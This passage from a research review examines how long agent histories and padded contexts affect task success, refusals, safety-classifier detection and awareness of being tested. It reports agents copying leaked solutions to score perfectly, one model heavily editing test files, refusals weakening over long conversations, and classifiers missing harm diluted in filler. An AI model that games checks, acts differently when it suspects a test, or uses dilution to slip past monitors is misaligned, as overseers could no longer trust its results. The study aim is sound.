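| Natural | −0.44 | 60.8% |
| Padded | −0.40 | 64.5% |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 36.3% |

The last column starts every form at 90 percent to compare the slopes, but the real starting points differed. Success was lower with padding than with the natural history at every number of operations. If the padded form started at 70 percent instead, with its slope of −0.40, it would end at 32 percent, about half of what the natural form reaches. A padded test of this kind could therefore predict how quickly performance declines but greatly underestimate how often the model succeeds.

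The match between the two slopes is also less exact than it looks. Mittal reports that they don't differ significantly (p = 0.51), but that doesn't prove they are equal. If the p-value comes from an ordinary test based on the normal distribution, the difference has a standard error of about 0.06, and the true padded slope could be anywhere from about −0.28 to −0.52.

The slopes also don't describe any particular model, because Mittal pooled all the models and tasks. The formula p^t fit success best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. By that formula, a model with 90 percent success at 2 operations would have 0.9^16, or 18.5 percent, at 32. The pooled slope is much gentler, probably because it mixes combinations that are still near 100 percent with others that have already reached zero.

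ToolQA is the only task in which the model chooses its own next action, and so determines what it reads next. Mittal ran it only in the natural form, so the study has no padded version to compare. Success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. Qwen2.5-72B solved every problem with 2 or 4 steps, 87 percent of those with 8 and 13 percent of those with 16. GPT-4o mini went from 100 percent at 4 steps to 7 percent at 16. These percentages are all consistent with about 15 runs each, and nearly all the models date from 2024.

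### Whether steps or tokens cause the decline

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. If long contexts were the problem, shortening them in the compressed form should have helped, but the decline became steeper.

Shortening the history also removed information. The model could no longer check the summary against its earlier balances and calculations, so any error in the summary would stay. This loss could explain the steeper slope even if length also does harm. The contexts were probably short to begin with, since 32 small operations and their answers are unlikely to fill more than a few thousand tokens, so the results can't support many conclusions about contexts of 100,000 tokens. Mittal does show that performance can fall a long way before length becomes a plausible cause.

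Single-step accuracy fell from 58 percent in the first third of long runs to 44 percent in the last third. With a constant error rate per step, it would have stayed the same. The decline is consistent with self-conditioning, but also with a simpler process in which one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong.

A proper test of the claim would keep the task fixed and vary how much earlier text the model sees. Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), in *No Reset*, came close to this with real software problems. They took 420 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of bugs and feature requests from public code repositories, and had agents solve up to 40 from the same repository in a row. Before each task, the software restored the code to that task's starting point so that earlier changes couldn't help or hurt, but the conversation and the agent's own files carried over. The researchers compared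 each task with the same task in a fresh session.

The long sessions used two context window sizes. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the software repeatedly replaced older history with summaries. With a window of a million, it kept almost everything, and the history grew to about 900,000 tokens. The table shows changes from fresh sessions in percentage points.

| Model | Solved in fresh sessions | Change with a 200,000-token window | Change with a million-token window |
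|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 | −15.1 |

All three models did worse when they could see more of their own history. The tasks and the work they required were the same, so extra required steps can't explain the losses. The result contradicts Mittal's claim as a general rule, but it doesn't show that length alone is responsible, because the study didn't test the models with 900,000 tokens of someone else's text.

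### How a history changes the way an agent works

Froger and colleagues' agents also wrote less in long sessions than in fresh ones. With the 200,000-token window, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 46 percent fewer tokens per coding task, GPT-5.4 20 percent fewer and DeepSeek v4 Pro 60 percent fewer. They opened fewer files and started editing sooner. For Claude and GPT this was mostly efficient, since their context already contained information about the repository. DeepSeek, however, made broad changes early and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions.

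A full context window can't be the reason for the reduced effort, because in a second benchmark, GAIA2, which simulates a personal assistant on a phone, agents were already doing less by the second task. They also wrote small programs and reused them later. One program fetched the user's contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, even if there were more. Runs using programs with such fixed limits succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, compared with 86.7 percent for runs using programs that checked for completeness. The comparison doesn't adjust for task difficulty, but it illustrates how an old assumption can affect later work through a file as well as through the context.

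GPT-5.4's average success rate on coding tasks barely changed with the smaller window, but the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

The most worrying example comes from a pilot run that the researchers left out of their results. A configuration error had left the repository's hidden history readable, including the official solutions. Agents in long sessions discovered this during the early tasks, copied the solutions, and reached 100 percent success by the third task. Agents in fresh sessions never did so. Neutral filler wouldn't have led to this behavior either, because the agents learned it from their own earlier work.

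Training with long histories can reduce the losses. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model from Meta, lost 20.2 points on the coding tasks in long sessions. After further training on separate assistant tasks, it lost 21.9 points. Training it on the same tasks, each placed after about 100,000 tokens of history that the model had produced earlier, reduced the loss to 6.3 points. Training on six tasks in a row after such a history reduced it to 6.0 points. A model's ability to work with its own long history thus seems to be partly a separate skill, which it doesn't learn from solving tasks one at a time.

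### Text inserted into a task in progress

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, inserted text into a history that a model was still building. The task had 400 steps, each with one record containing a short code and two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate. Otherwise, it had to number the record, repeat the code and add the numbers. The model was Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, and its answers went into its history, right or wrong.

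Without an added block of text, the model never lost count in 20 runs of 400 steps. When a block of irrelevant text preceded each new record, it lost count in all 20 runs, with the first error at a median of step 114. When the block was a list of the codes it had already seen, which is useful for finding duplicates, it also lost count in all 20 runs, with the first error at a median of step 18. Neither block had a clear effect on the additions.

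The longer context can't explain the miscounting. At step 100 the prompt had about 5,860 tokens without a block and 6,670 with the irrelevant one, and a run without blocks passes that length long before step 400. Relevance doesn't seem to explain it either. In a later experiment, Serval replaced the useful list with one of the same form whose codes never occurred in the task. The model lost count in 19 of 20 runs with each list, and about equally early, but the comparison is too imprecise to rule out a difference.

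In another experiment, Serval changed one number in the model's own earlier output, making it 10 too high. The model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder with the correct number came before every later record, the model returned to the right count within two steps. The reminder also kept the model from losing count when the irrelevant text was present. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 when neutral text of the reminder's length was added, and in none when the reminder was added instead.

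A model can count by reading its last number and adding one, so anything that interferes with this step can break the count, even if the model can still find facts easily. In Liu's lookup tests, thousands of tokens of neutral filler had almost no effect on a model of similar type, because the answer was in one unchanging sentence. The position of the inserted text may also matter. Serval's blocks separated the model's last answer from the new record, whereas filler at the beginning of the context would leave the most recent steps together.

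The list of codes also improved one part of the task but made another much worse. On one of Serval's two machines, it cut errors about duplicates to roughly a quarter of the usual rate. A single score for the whole task could hide both effects.

### Larger environments with the same instructions

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) lets the context grow through the agent's own exploration instead of inserting text. It adapts 15 office and data tasks and varies how much information the environment contains. In one task, the agent has to find all of a student's final exams in course announcements and emails and enter them in a spreadsheet. The instruction stays the same, but a generator can add more courses, announcements and emails, including irrelevant messages and courses without exams.

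The researchers measured an environment's size by having a script collect everything the agent would need to read and counting the tokens. They made five versions of every task at each of seven sizes, for a total of 75 per size. The table shows the percentage that each model completed at four of the sizes.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 256,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
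| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

The declines are much steeper than those of the strongest models in padded tests. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in the smallest environments but fell behind GPT-5.2 in the largest, so the ranking at one size wouldn't be right for another.

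Some failures could not occur in a test where the model receives all the text at once. In one run, the agent had to find certain products in a shop with more than 200 items. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified, and stopped. In another, it correctly read a vibration value of 1.61 from a machine and later wrote down 2.46. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the number of tool calls stopped increasing for most models, although the amount to read kept growing.

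Zeng and colleagues present the design as a way to isolate context length, but a larger environment also adds distractors and steps. A student with 20 courses has more exams to find and more rows to enter than one with 5, and every extra row is another chance for error. The size of the environment also differs from the length of the context. With the environment set to 128,000 tokens, runs by Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 101,000 tokens and those by GPT-5.2 about 141,000. Claude's window held only 200,000 tokens and DeepSeek's 130,000, so the software cut off the oldest text in runs that exceeded these limits, and that text may include the instruction itself.

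The researchers also let models write short programs that call the tools and return only the final result. At 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's score from 38.7 to 49.3 percent and DeepSeek's from 10.7 to 24.0 percent, and shortened their runs. The environment and the goal were unchanged, so the models could evidently do more of these tasks than they first completed. But a program reduces both the number of decisions and the amount of text, so this result doesn't separate the effect of steps from the effect of tokens either.

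### Why removing history helps in some studies and hurts in others

Several of these research groups tried giving an agent less of its history, with conflicting results.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | All but the most recent turns | The model kept an accurate total for longer |
| Wang and colleagues | One or two failed actions | Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points for one and 13.6 to 20.0 for two |
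| Mittal | Older turns, replaced by a carried state | Success declined faster |
| Froger and colleagues, coding | Raw history, replaced by summaries at 200,000 tokens | Smaller losses than with 900,000 tokens |
| Froger and colleagues, assistant tasks | Most history, with a window of 32,000 tokens | Success in fresh sessions fell by 2 to 12 points |
| Zeng and colleagues | Half of the old tool results each time the context reached a limit | One or two more tasks solved out of 75 |

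The results probably differ because the agent still needed the missing text in some tasks but not in others. In Sinha's task, the latest total contains everything that matters from earlier turns, so forgetting the rest removes only old mistakes. The coding tasks in a long session are independent of one another, so replacing finished work with a summary does little harm. A window of 32,000 tokens, however, can remove part of the task that the agent is still working on. In Mittal's Ledger, the agent has to preserve several balances, and one of them can be wrong in the carried state.

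The histories also differ in length, and removing 900,000 tokens can help a model much more than removing a few thousand. Reasoning may matter as well. Sinha and colleagues found no self-conditioning in thinking models, whereas Froger and colleagues' models used high reasoning effort and still did worse with long histories. Those histories contained code, habits and partly relevant knowledge as well as errors, so a model that resists wrong totals can still be affected by other material in its history.

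Despite these differences, the studies all show that the content of a history matters as well as its length. Failed actions do more harm than neutral turns of the same size, a wrong number in the model's own output persists, and earlier work changes how thoroughly an agent checks the next task. Similarly, in HaystackCraft's search rounds, a model's own rewording misdirected its later searches. The ALFWorld experiment shows that neutral padding can reproduce part of the loss in accuracy, but padding does not contain bad programs or shortcuts that an agent might remember and reuse.

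None of these studies compares a long accumulated history with the same amount of neutral text before the same task, but Froger and colleagues' setup could be extended to do so. A tester would save a long coding session just before its thirtieth task, then run that task once after the saved history and once after the same amount of neutral text.

| Context before the task | What changes from the row above |
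|---|---|
| Nothing | (baseline) |
| Unrelated essays | Length |
| Another model's session in a different repository | The text is a record of work |
| Another model's session in the same repository | The work is related to the task |
| The model's own session in the same repository | The model wrote it |

The last four contexts should have equal length, and the files on disk should be the same in every run, so that leftover programs don't give one condition an advantage. The tester should record effort, checks and shortcuts as well as success, since GPT-5.4's average score barely changed while its consistency fell. The fourth context is the hardest to interpret, because a model may notice that it didn't write the earlier turns. The thirtieth task could be a harmful request instead of a coding problem.

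## Refusals and harm detection in padded contexts

The studies of agents' histories measured how well the agents worked, while safety tests measure things such as whether a model refuses a harmful request or a classifier notices harmful text. Filler may change whether a model refuses, even though the harmful request is usually in plain view. It can also leave the model too confused to carry out the request, which some scoring methods count as safety.

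### Harmful tasks with up to 800,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests for agents. Its public test set has 44 tasks in eight categories, such as fraud and disinformation. The tools are simulated, so the agent's actions have no effect outside the test. The benchmark also includes harmless versions of these tasks. For example, a harmful task might ask the agent to delete a competitor's backups, while the harmless version might ask it to delete the user's own expired backups.

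The researchers used the easiest form of each task, with step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first, so that poor planning wouldn't cause failures. A rubric gives each run a score from 0 to 1 for the steps completed, and a language model judges whether the agent refused. There were four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- fiction in one of five genres
- encyclopedia articles and textbook passages related to the category of the task
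- descriptions of other AgentHarm tasks, with an instruction to ignore them

The padding came either before the task or directly after it. Its length ranged from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens, with one longer run of 800,000 for GPT-4.1-nano. The table shows the results for increasing numbers of random tokens added after the task.

| Model | Score on harmless tasks | Score on harmful tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
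|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% | Fell to about a third | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Dropped steeply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens | Fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Rose up to 50,000 tokens, then returned to about its starting level | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit |
| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest test | Low throughout | Very high throughout |

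Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures for Grok. In the abstract, its refusal rate falls to about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens. In the results section, the rate halves, which would leave it at about 40 percent. The rate falls in both accounts, so padding did make one model refuse more and another refuse less. A tester therefore can't estimate a model's refusal rate without padding by adjusting the padded rate by a fixed amount.

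### Lost ability that looks like safety

An agent completes a harmful task only if it attempts the task and is able to finish it. If refused tasks score zero, the average score on harmful tasks is

H = (1 − r) × c,

where r is the refusal rate and c is the average score on the tasks that the agent attempts. H falls when r rises, but it also falls when c does, and a fall in c only means that the agent has become worse at its work.

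The harmless twins provide an estimate of how c changes, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them halved. The share of harmful tasks it attempted fell from about 95 to 60 percent, a factor of 0.63. Multiplying the two gives a predicted score on harmful tasks of 0.5 × 0.63, or 32 percent of the original, which matches the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues observed. Lost ability accounts for the larger part of this apparent gain in safety. At 800,000 tokens the model refused less often than at 200,000 but performed worse, which refusals can't explain.

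The same problem may hide a loss of safety in Grok. Its score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so it could hardly complete a harmful task even if it rarely refused. Suppose a later model keeps c at 0.8 at that length. If its refusal rate falls from 80 to 40 percent, its score on harmful tasks triples from 0.16 to 0.48. If the rate falls to 10 percent, the score reaches 0.72. Grok's unclear refusal rate would therefore make a large difference to a more capable model's score on harmful tasks.

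DeepSeek is the most informative of the four because it kept most of its ability. It refused slightly less often at moderate lengths, and its score on harmful tasks rose. The change was small, but it is the only case in the study where padding led an agent to do more harm.

The estimate from harmless twins counts refusals of harmless tasks as lost ability, because they lower the agent's score on those tasks. Subtracting the refusal rate on harmless tasks from the rate on harmful ones helps by showing how much more often the agent refuses harmful tasks. For an agent that refuses 40 percent of harmful tasks and 30 percent of harmless ones, the difference is only 10 percentage points. Grok refused some harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals in long contexts. For example, an agent that has lost track of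 its task may produce a reply that a judge mistakes for a refusal.

A refusal can also come too late, after the agent has already called at least one tool. This happened in a small share of the refused tasks, and the share grew with context length, especially for Grok. An agent that gathers private information and then refuses to publish it counts as having refused, just like one that refused at the start.

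### How the kind and position of padding matter

All the refusal rates in the table come from tests with random tokens placed after the task, which is about the least like ordinary use of any condition in the study. Liu's objection to padding with thousands of spaces probably applies to random tokens too.

For the other kinds of padding, Hadeliya and colleagues mainly compare scores on harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by related text, random tokens and other task descriptions. Coherent text interfered less with the agent's work, so the agent completed more of the harmful tasks. A tester who used random tokens would overestimate how safe this agent is after the same amount of fiction. Grok's scores showed no clear order, and they converged across all four kinds of padding once its performance collapsed.

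The performance of both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok fell less when the random tokens came before the task than when they came after it. Hadeliya and colleagues put padding before the task to imitate a context full of past interactions, in which the newest request comes last. When padding follows the task, the agent has to look back past all of it to find its instructions.

The refusal rates are also hard to compare between models. GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative without openly refusing, and the usual judge missed this, so the researchers gave GPT-5 a different judge and stricter instructions. They also accessed some models through an outside provider that may apply its own filters. The study shows that refusals can be unstable in very long inputs, but it cannot establish whether 200,000 tokens of an agent's own work would shift them by the same amount or in the same direction.

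### Safety classifiers and diluted evidence

Many developers also use safety classifiers, separate models that label prompts and replies as safe or unsafe. A classifier doesn't have to carry out the task in a prompt, so testers are much less likely to confuse refusal with a lost ability to do the task.

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 open classifiers, two of them at both strict and loose settings, giving 15 sets of results. They placed passages with known labels at five positions in Wikipedia text, at lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, they first ran it through a group of the classifiers and removed every piece that any of them marked unsafe.

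Padding a text makes it longer and also reduces the share of its words that are unsafe. To separate the two effects, the researchers made a second set in which copies of the unsafe passage fill the whole text. The table shows the percentage of unsafe passages that the classifiers caught, averaged over the 13 models at their strict settings.

| Text | 256 words | 32,768 words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
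| Unsafe passage in neutral filler | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution does more damage than length. The gap is large enough to make this likely, but the second row doesn't isolate the effect of length. Every copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm, which could make length look less damaging than it is. But a text that repeats one passage hundreds of times is unusual input, which could lower detection for reasons unrelated to length.

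Individual classifiers differed widely. WildGuard's detection rate fell from 86.4 percent to almost zero, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's fell only from 83.7 to 68.9 percent. WildGuard's decline was partly a formatting problem, since about 40 percent of its answers on the longest texts didn't follow the required format and the researchers counted these as errors. Long inputs mostly make classifiers miss harm rather than raise false alarms. Across all 15 sets of results, accuracy on safe passages rose by an average of 1.3 points. It fell in only four, and Chen and colleagues attribute those declines to answers in the wrong format.

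The researchers also measured attention in six classifiers. As the text became 128 times longer, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 with neutral filler, but rose when the passage was repeated. The attention formula predicts this for filler with low scores. The researchers then increased attention on the unsafe passage eightfold in the 5 percent of heads that were most selective for it. Detection rose by 6.4 points, a modest gain compared with what the classifiers had lost. The same change in randomly chosen heads made almost no difference. Liu's lookup study did not test attention this directly.

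In a further test on texts of 8,000 words or more, the six classifiers caught 47.8 percent of unsafe passages when they could attend to the whole text and 70.2 percent when masking limited their attention to the passage. When masking limited their attention to an equal amount of harmless filler, they still labeled 24 percent of the texts unsafe, so some correct answers in long contexts may not depend on the unsafe passage. These figures are approximate because masking itself can disturb a model, as it did in Liu's experiments.

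Cutting the text into short pieces and labeling each one separately restored most of the lost performance. On the longest texts, a score that accounts for both missed harm and false alarms rose from 40 to 79 out of 100. The classifiers could evidently still recognize the harmful passages. But the method depends on a single piece containing the harm, so it would fail if the danger only became clear from two messages far apart.

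The result doesn't depend on using Wikipedia as filler. Between the shortest and longest texts, detection fell by 41.3 points with filler from real chats, 34.7 with program code, and 33.0 with Chinese encyclopedia text. The chats look more like what a classifier reads in use, but they are still padding. Chen and colleagues call for datasets from naturally occurring interactions.

### Surroundings on the same topic

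Chen and colleagues found that models detect harm better when the surrounding text is on a related topic, although such text usually makes it harder for a model to find a fact. They placed each passage both in randomly chosen Wikipedia text and in the Wikipedia text most similar to it in meaning, at the same length and position. Detection was higher in the related text at all eight lengths, by 1.7 to 4.5 points on average. Only GPT-OSS-SafeGuard had lower detection in the related text.

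The researchers call this priming. They think text on the same topic keeps the classifier sensitive to risk, while unrelated text spreads its attention away from the unsafe passage.

The direction may differ because the tasks require different kinds of answers. In a lookup, a distractor can lead the model to a wrong answer, such as K2 instead of K4. A classifier gives the whole text a single label, so related text can take attention from the evidence and still support the right answer. For example, if the unsafe passage is about making a poison, an encyclopedia article on toxicology may take some attention, but it is more likely to push the label toward "unsafe" than toward "safe".

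But the related text may simply make a classifier more likely to label any passage unsafe. A tester could check this by placing safe passages in related text and counting the false alarms. If false alarms rise as much as detection does, the classifier is flagging more passages without getting any better at telling harmful text from harmless text. The comparison by Chen and colleagues covers only unsafe passages, so it can't test for this. Their filtering doesn't rule it out either, because a hundred articles on poisons may look unsafe together even if each one passed by itself.

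A model may react differently to related text when it has to respond to a request. In *LongSafety*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected web documents on sensitive subjects and had people write risky instructions to go with them, such as a request to summarize ways of obtaining personal data illegally. For 400 of these instructions, they compared four contexts: none, random words, a document about a different kind of harm, and the original document. The last three were the same length.

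All four models tested, two from OpenAI and two Llama models, gave the fewest safe responses with the original document. Random words had a similar effect to documents about other harms. The difference between related and unrelated text was larger for the OpenAI models than for the Llama models.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Effect of related text, compared with unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
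| Chen and colleagues | Detection of an unsafe passage | Slightly higher |
| Lu and colleagues | Safe responses to risky instructions | Lower |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmful tasks | Slightly lower |

These results don't necessarily conflict. A document about the subject of a harmful request can supply material for an answer and make the request look like ordinary work on a text. A classifier doesn't answer the request, so the same document mainly makes it more likely to flag the text as harmful. Lu and colleagues also kept, for each document, the instruction most likely to cause trouble. This favors finding a strong effect for the original document, because nobody selected the instructions to work with the other documents.

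Another experiment varied length by adding paragraphs in order of relevance. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the context grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost most of their safety with the first 500 words and then changed little. In Gao's retrieval experiments, too, a small amount of related text caused most of the decline.

The main comparison exaggerates the effect of a long context. GPT-4o responded safely to 73.7 percent of the instructions alone, but to only 40.4 percent with documents. With documents, the model answered each instruction twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and both answers had to be safe. Even if the document made no difference, the score would drop to 0.737², or 54 percent, if the two answers were independent. The answers are probably correlated, so the scoring rule lowers the score by less than that, but it still accounts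 for part of the 33-point drop.

### Refusals in conversations that built up

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) generated conversations by having one copy of a model play a user who keeps pursuing the same harmful goal and another copy play the assistant. They tested three open models with between 3 and 26 billion parameters on two goals, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A safety classifier labeled every reply.

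Depending on the model and the goal, 85 to 100 percent of the first replies were safe. The share fell to between 38 and 61 percent after 11 messages, and to between 15 and 44 percent after 101. The simulated user's messages tended to become safer over the same period, so increasingly explicit requests can't easily explain the decline. The assistant's earlier concessions may have encouraged later ones, much as errors recorded in an agent's history lead to further errors.

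Salmani and Lewis don't claim that length caused the decline, because repetition, the number of messages and earlier concessions all increase with length. The judge, Llama Guard 4, is another source of uncertainty. In *LongGuard*, it caught 55.5 percent of unsafe passages in the shortest texts and 7.3 percent in the longest. The true decline is steeper than the reported one if the judge misses more harm as a conversation grows, and gentler if a conversation full of harmful requests makes it more likely to flag harmless replies.

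An agent's own steps seem to weaken refusals less than a persistent user does. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compares AgentHarm refusals after a single exchange with refusals over a whole run. Across eight models, the two rates differed by an average of 6.3 points, with four models refusing more over the whole run and four refusing less. The two tests also used different prompts and tools, so the added steps may not explain even these differences.

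The subject of a conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that shows how far the model has moved from its usual assistant character. Coding and other bounded tasks kept models close to that character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away from it. Limiting this movement reduced harmful responses. A hundred messages about a backup server and a hundred about a user's despair may therefore have opposite effects on the next reply, and neutral filler of the same length can't represent both.

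Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, also found that refusals depended on the subject. In one 86-turn dialogue, a model readily analyzed outside companies but repeatedly declined to assess its own provider. Because this is a single case without a control, it does not show how common the pattern is or whether the dialogue's length contributed.

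In tests on suicide and self-harm published in December 2025, Anthropic measured how often its models responded appropriately to single messages with clear risk, in longer test conversations, and when continuing a real user's conversation from the middle.

| Model | Single messages | Longer test conversations | Real conversations, continued midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
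| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The three models score about the same on single messages, but Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 differ by 55 points on the real conversations. Older Claude models wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, sometimes badly, and Anthropic explains that the new model reads them as its own. The test therefore measures how well a model recovers from an earlier model's mistakes, not how often it would get into such a conversation. The prompts also differ from column to column, so the decline from left to right reflects both the conversation history and the difficulty of the cases.

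OpenAI has described similar problems but given fewer numbers. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that later updates improved safe responses in long test conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates.

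OpenAI's work on agents found a more direct link between ability and safety. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training a model to remember them better kept it aligned for longer. When safe behavior depends on a rule given at the start of a session, a recall test can also be informative about safety.

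### Histories that change the right answer

Sometimes a model should respond differently because of what came earlier. *DailySafe* (2026) tests this with pairs of conversations that differ in one user message. In one pair, a garage has a clearance of 2.10 meters, and the user has earlier said that a vehicle is either 2.26 or 2.00 meters tall. The final request, the images and the assistant's earlier replies are the same in both versions. The table shows how often models went along with the user's plan in 60 such pairs, with three runs of each.

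| Model | Danger present | Danger removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 17.2% | 85.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.7% | 71.1% |

When a model had intervened in the dangerous version, it went along with the plan in the safe version 70 to 83 percent of the time. These models clearly use the earlier message, although Claude Opus 5.5 was both the grader and one of the models tested. A test that places a request after neutral filler can't measure this kind of caution, because the filler contains no reason to intervene. Splitting the conversation into pieces for a classifier would separate the vehicle's height from the request.

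None of these studies compares an accumulated conversation with a padded one of the same length that ends in the same request. The padded experiments control length but lack a real history, and the conversation studies don't control length. As a result, it isn't yet clear how much of the decline in long conversations a padded test would have predicted.

The pairs in *DailySafe* would be a good place to start. A tester could put 50,000 tokens of neutral text between the vehicle's height and the final request, then repeat the test with 50,000 tokens of the same user and model planning the trip. Both runs would include the harmless version, in which the vehicle fits. If a model warns the user less often when the vehicle is too tall but behaves as before when it fits, the added text has made the model less cautious. If it gives the same reply in both versions, it has probably lost track of the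 height. Any difference in results between the two kinds of text would show what padding leaves out.

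## Signs that tell a model its context was constructed

In 2024, Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a needle test in which a sentence about pizza toppings was planted among documents about programming languages, startups and finding work you love. When asked about pizza toppings, the model quoted the sentence, which names figs, prosciutto and goat cheese as the most delicious combination. It added that the sentence seemed out of place and might have been inserted "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Anthropic printed the full reply in its Claude 3 model card. Alex Albert of Anthropic also posted it online, and VentureBeat quotes Albert's remark that the model "seemed to suspect that we were running an eval on it".

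The model commented that the needle might have been inserted as a test or a joke, but only after answering correctly, so the comment didn't affect its recall score. The model card doesn't report how often such comments occurred. The clue was the mismatch between the needle and the haystack, which some models may also use as a shortcut for finding the needle. Anthropic warned that the artificial task could become a limitation as models improve.

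### Why suspicion matters apart from difficulty

Padding can make a task harder, but a model that suspects a test may respond differently even when it can still do the task. For example, it might refuse a harmful request that it would carry out for a real user. The harmless twin tasks in AgentHarm help a tester correct for lost ability, but they don't reveal whether the model responded differently because it suspected a test.

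Suppose a model does harm at the rate h₁ when it suspects a test and h₀ when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share s_test of test runs and s_use of real sessions, and nothing else differs, the test result is off by

(s_test − s_use) × (h₁ − h₀).

In an invented example, a model suspects a test in 60 percent of padded runs and 5 percent of real sessions. It does harm 2 percent of the time when it suspects a test and 10 percent of the time when it doesn't. The harm rate is therefore 5.2 percent in the test and 9.6 percent in real sessions. Suspicion would cause no error if it were equally common in both settings or if it didn't change the harm rate.

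Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a test from saying so and from acting on that recognition.

### Text inserted into the model's own turns

Testers often prefill a model's reply, meaning they write part of it and let the model continue, as Anthropic did with Claude 2.1. A tester who gives a model a history with injected errors is prefilling on a larger scale.

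Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and asked each model seven versions of every question. They kept only the questions on which the model chose the same option all seven times. Then they inserted text that argued for the other option in one of three places:

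- the model's reasoning, which broke off in the middle of a sentence
- the first 25 words or so of its reply
- a complete earlier reply, after which the user asked for a final answer

After each response, the researchers asked the model whether any of its earlier text had been inserted. The model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first, and a correct "not me" counted as detection. GPT-5 separately judged whether the model had moved away from the inserted choice, which the researchers called resistance. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.5 as shares of all trials.

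| Place of the inserted text | Detected | Detected but followed | Resisted without detecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the reply | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The model never flagged its own untouched text, so these detections weren't lucky guesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected even more, catching 89 percent of the insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected almost none.

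Across models, detecting an inserted reply was nearly unrelated to resisting it, with a correlation of 0.08. A model that reliably prefers indie games can return to them without noticing that someone else wrote the earlier argument for blockbusters. In about half the cases where Opus 4.5 resisted an inserted reply, it gave its usual answer without comment.

Detection rates also depend on how the model is questioned. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on inserted reasoning rose from 72 to 96 percent when it had room to reason before answering. Balanced accuracy averages the share of its own text that the model claims and the share of inserted text that it rejects, so guessing gives 50 percent. Opus 4.5 did worse when the question didn't mention tampering, so asking about tampering seems to create some of the suspicion the question was meant to measure.

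### Disowning earlier turns without being asked

To find out what models do without such a question, Wang and colleagues took 198 conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns in each with text from another source. When they asked 14 models to rate how likely a turn was to have been replaced, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 percent of the time. But when they asked the models only to continue the conversation, every model mentioned tampering in less than 1 percent of its replies.

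In one of these conversations, a user is upset about a Holocaust denier, and the inserted turn is about the software LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of an insertion at 100 percent when asked directly, but when asked to continue the conversation, it responded to the user's distress and didn't mention LangChain.

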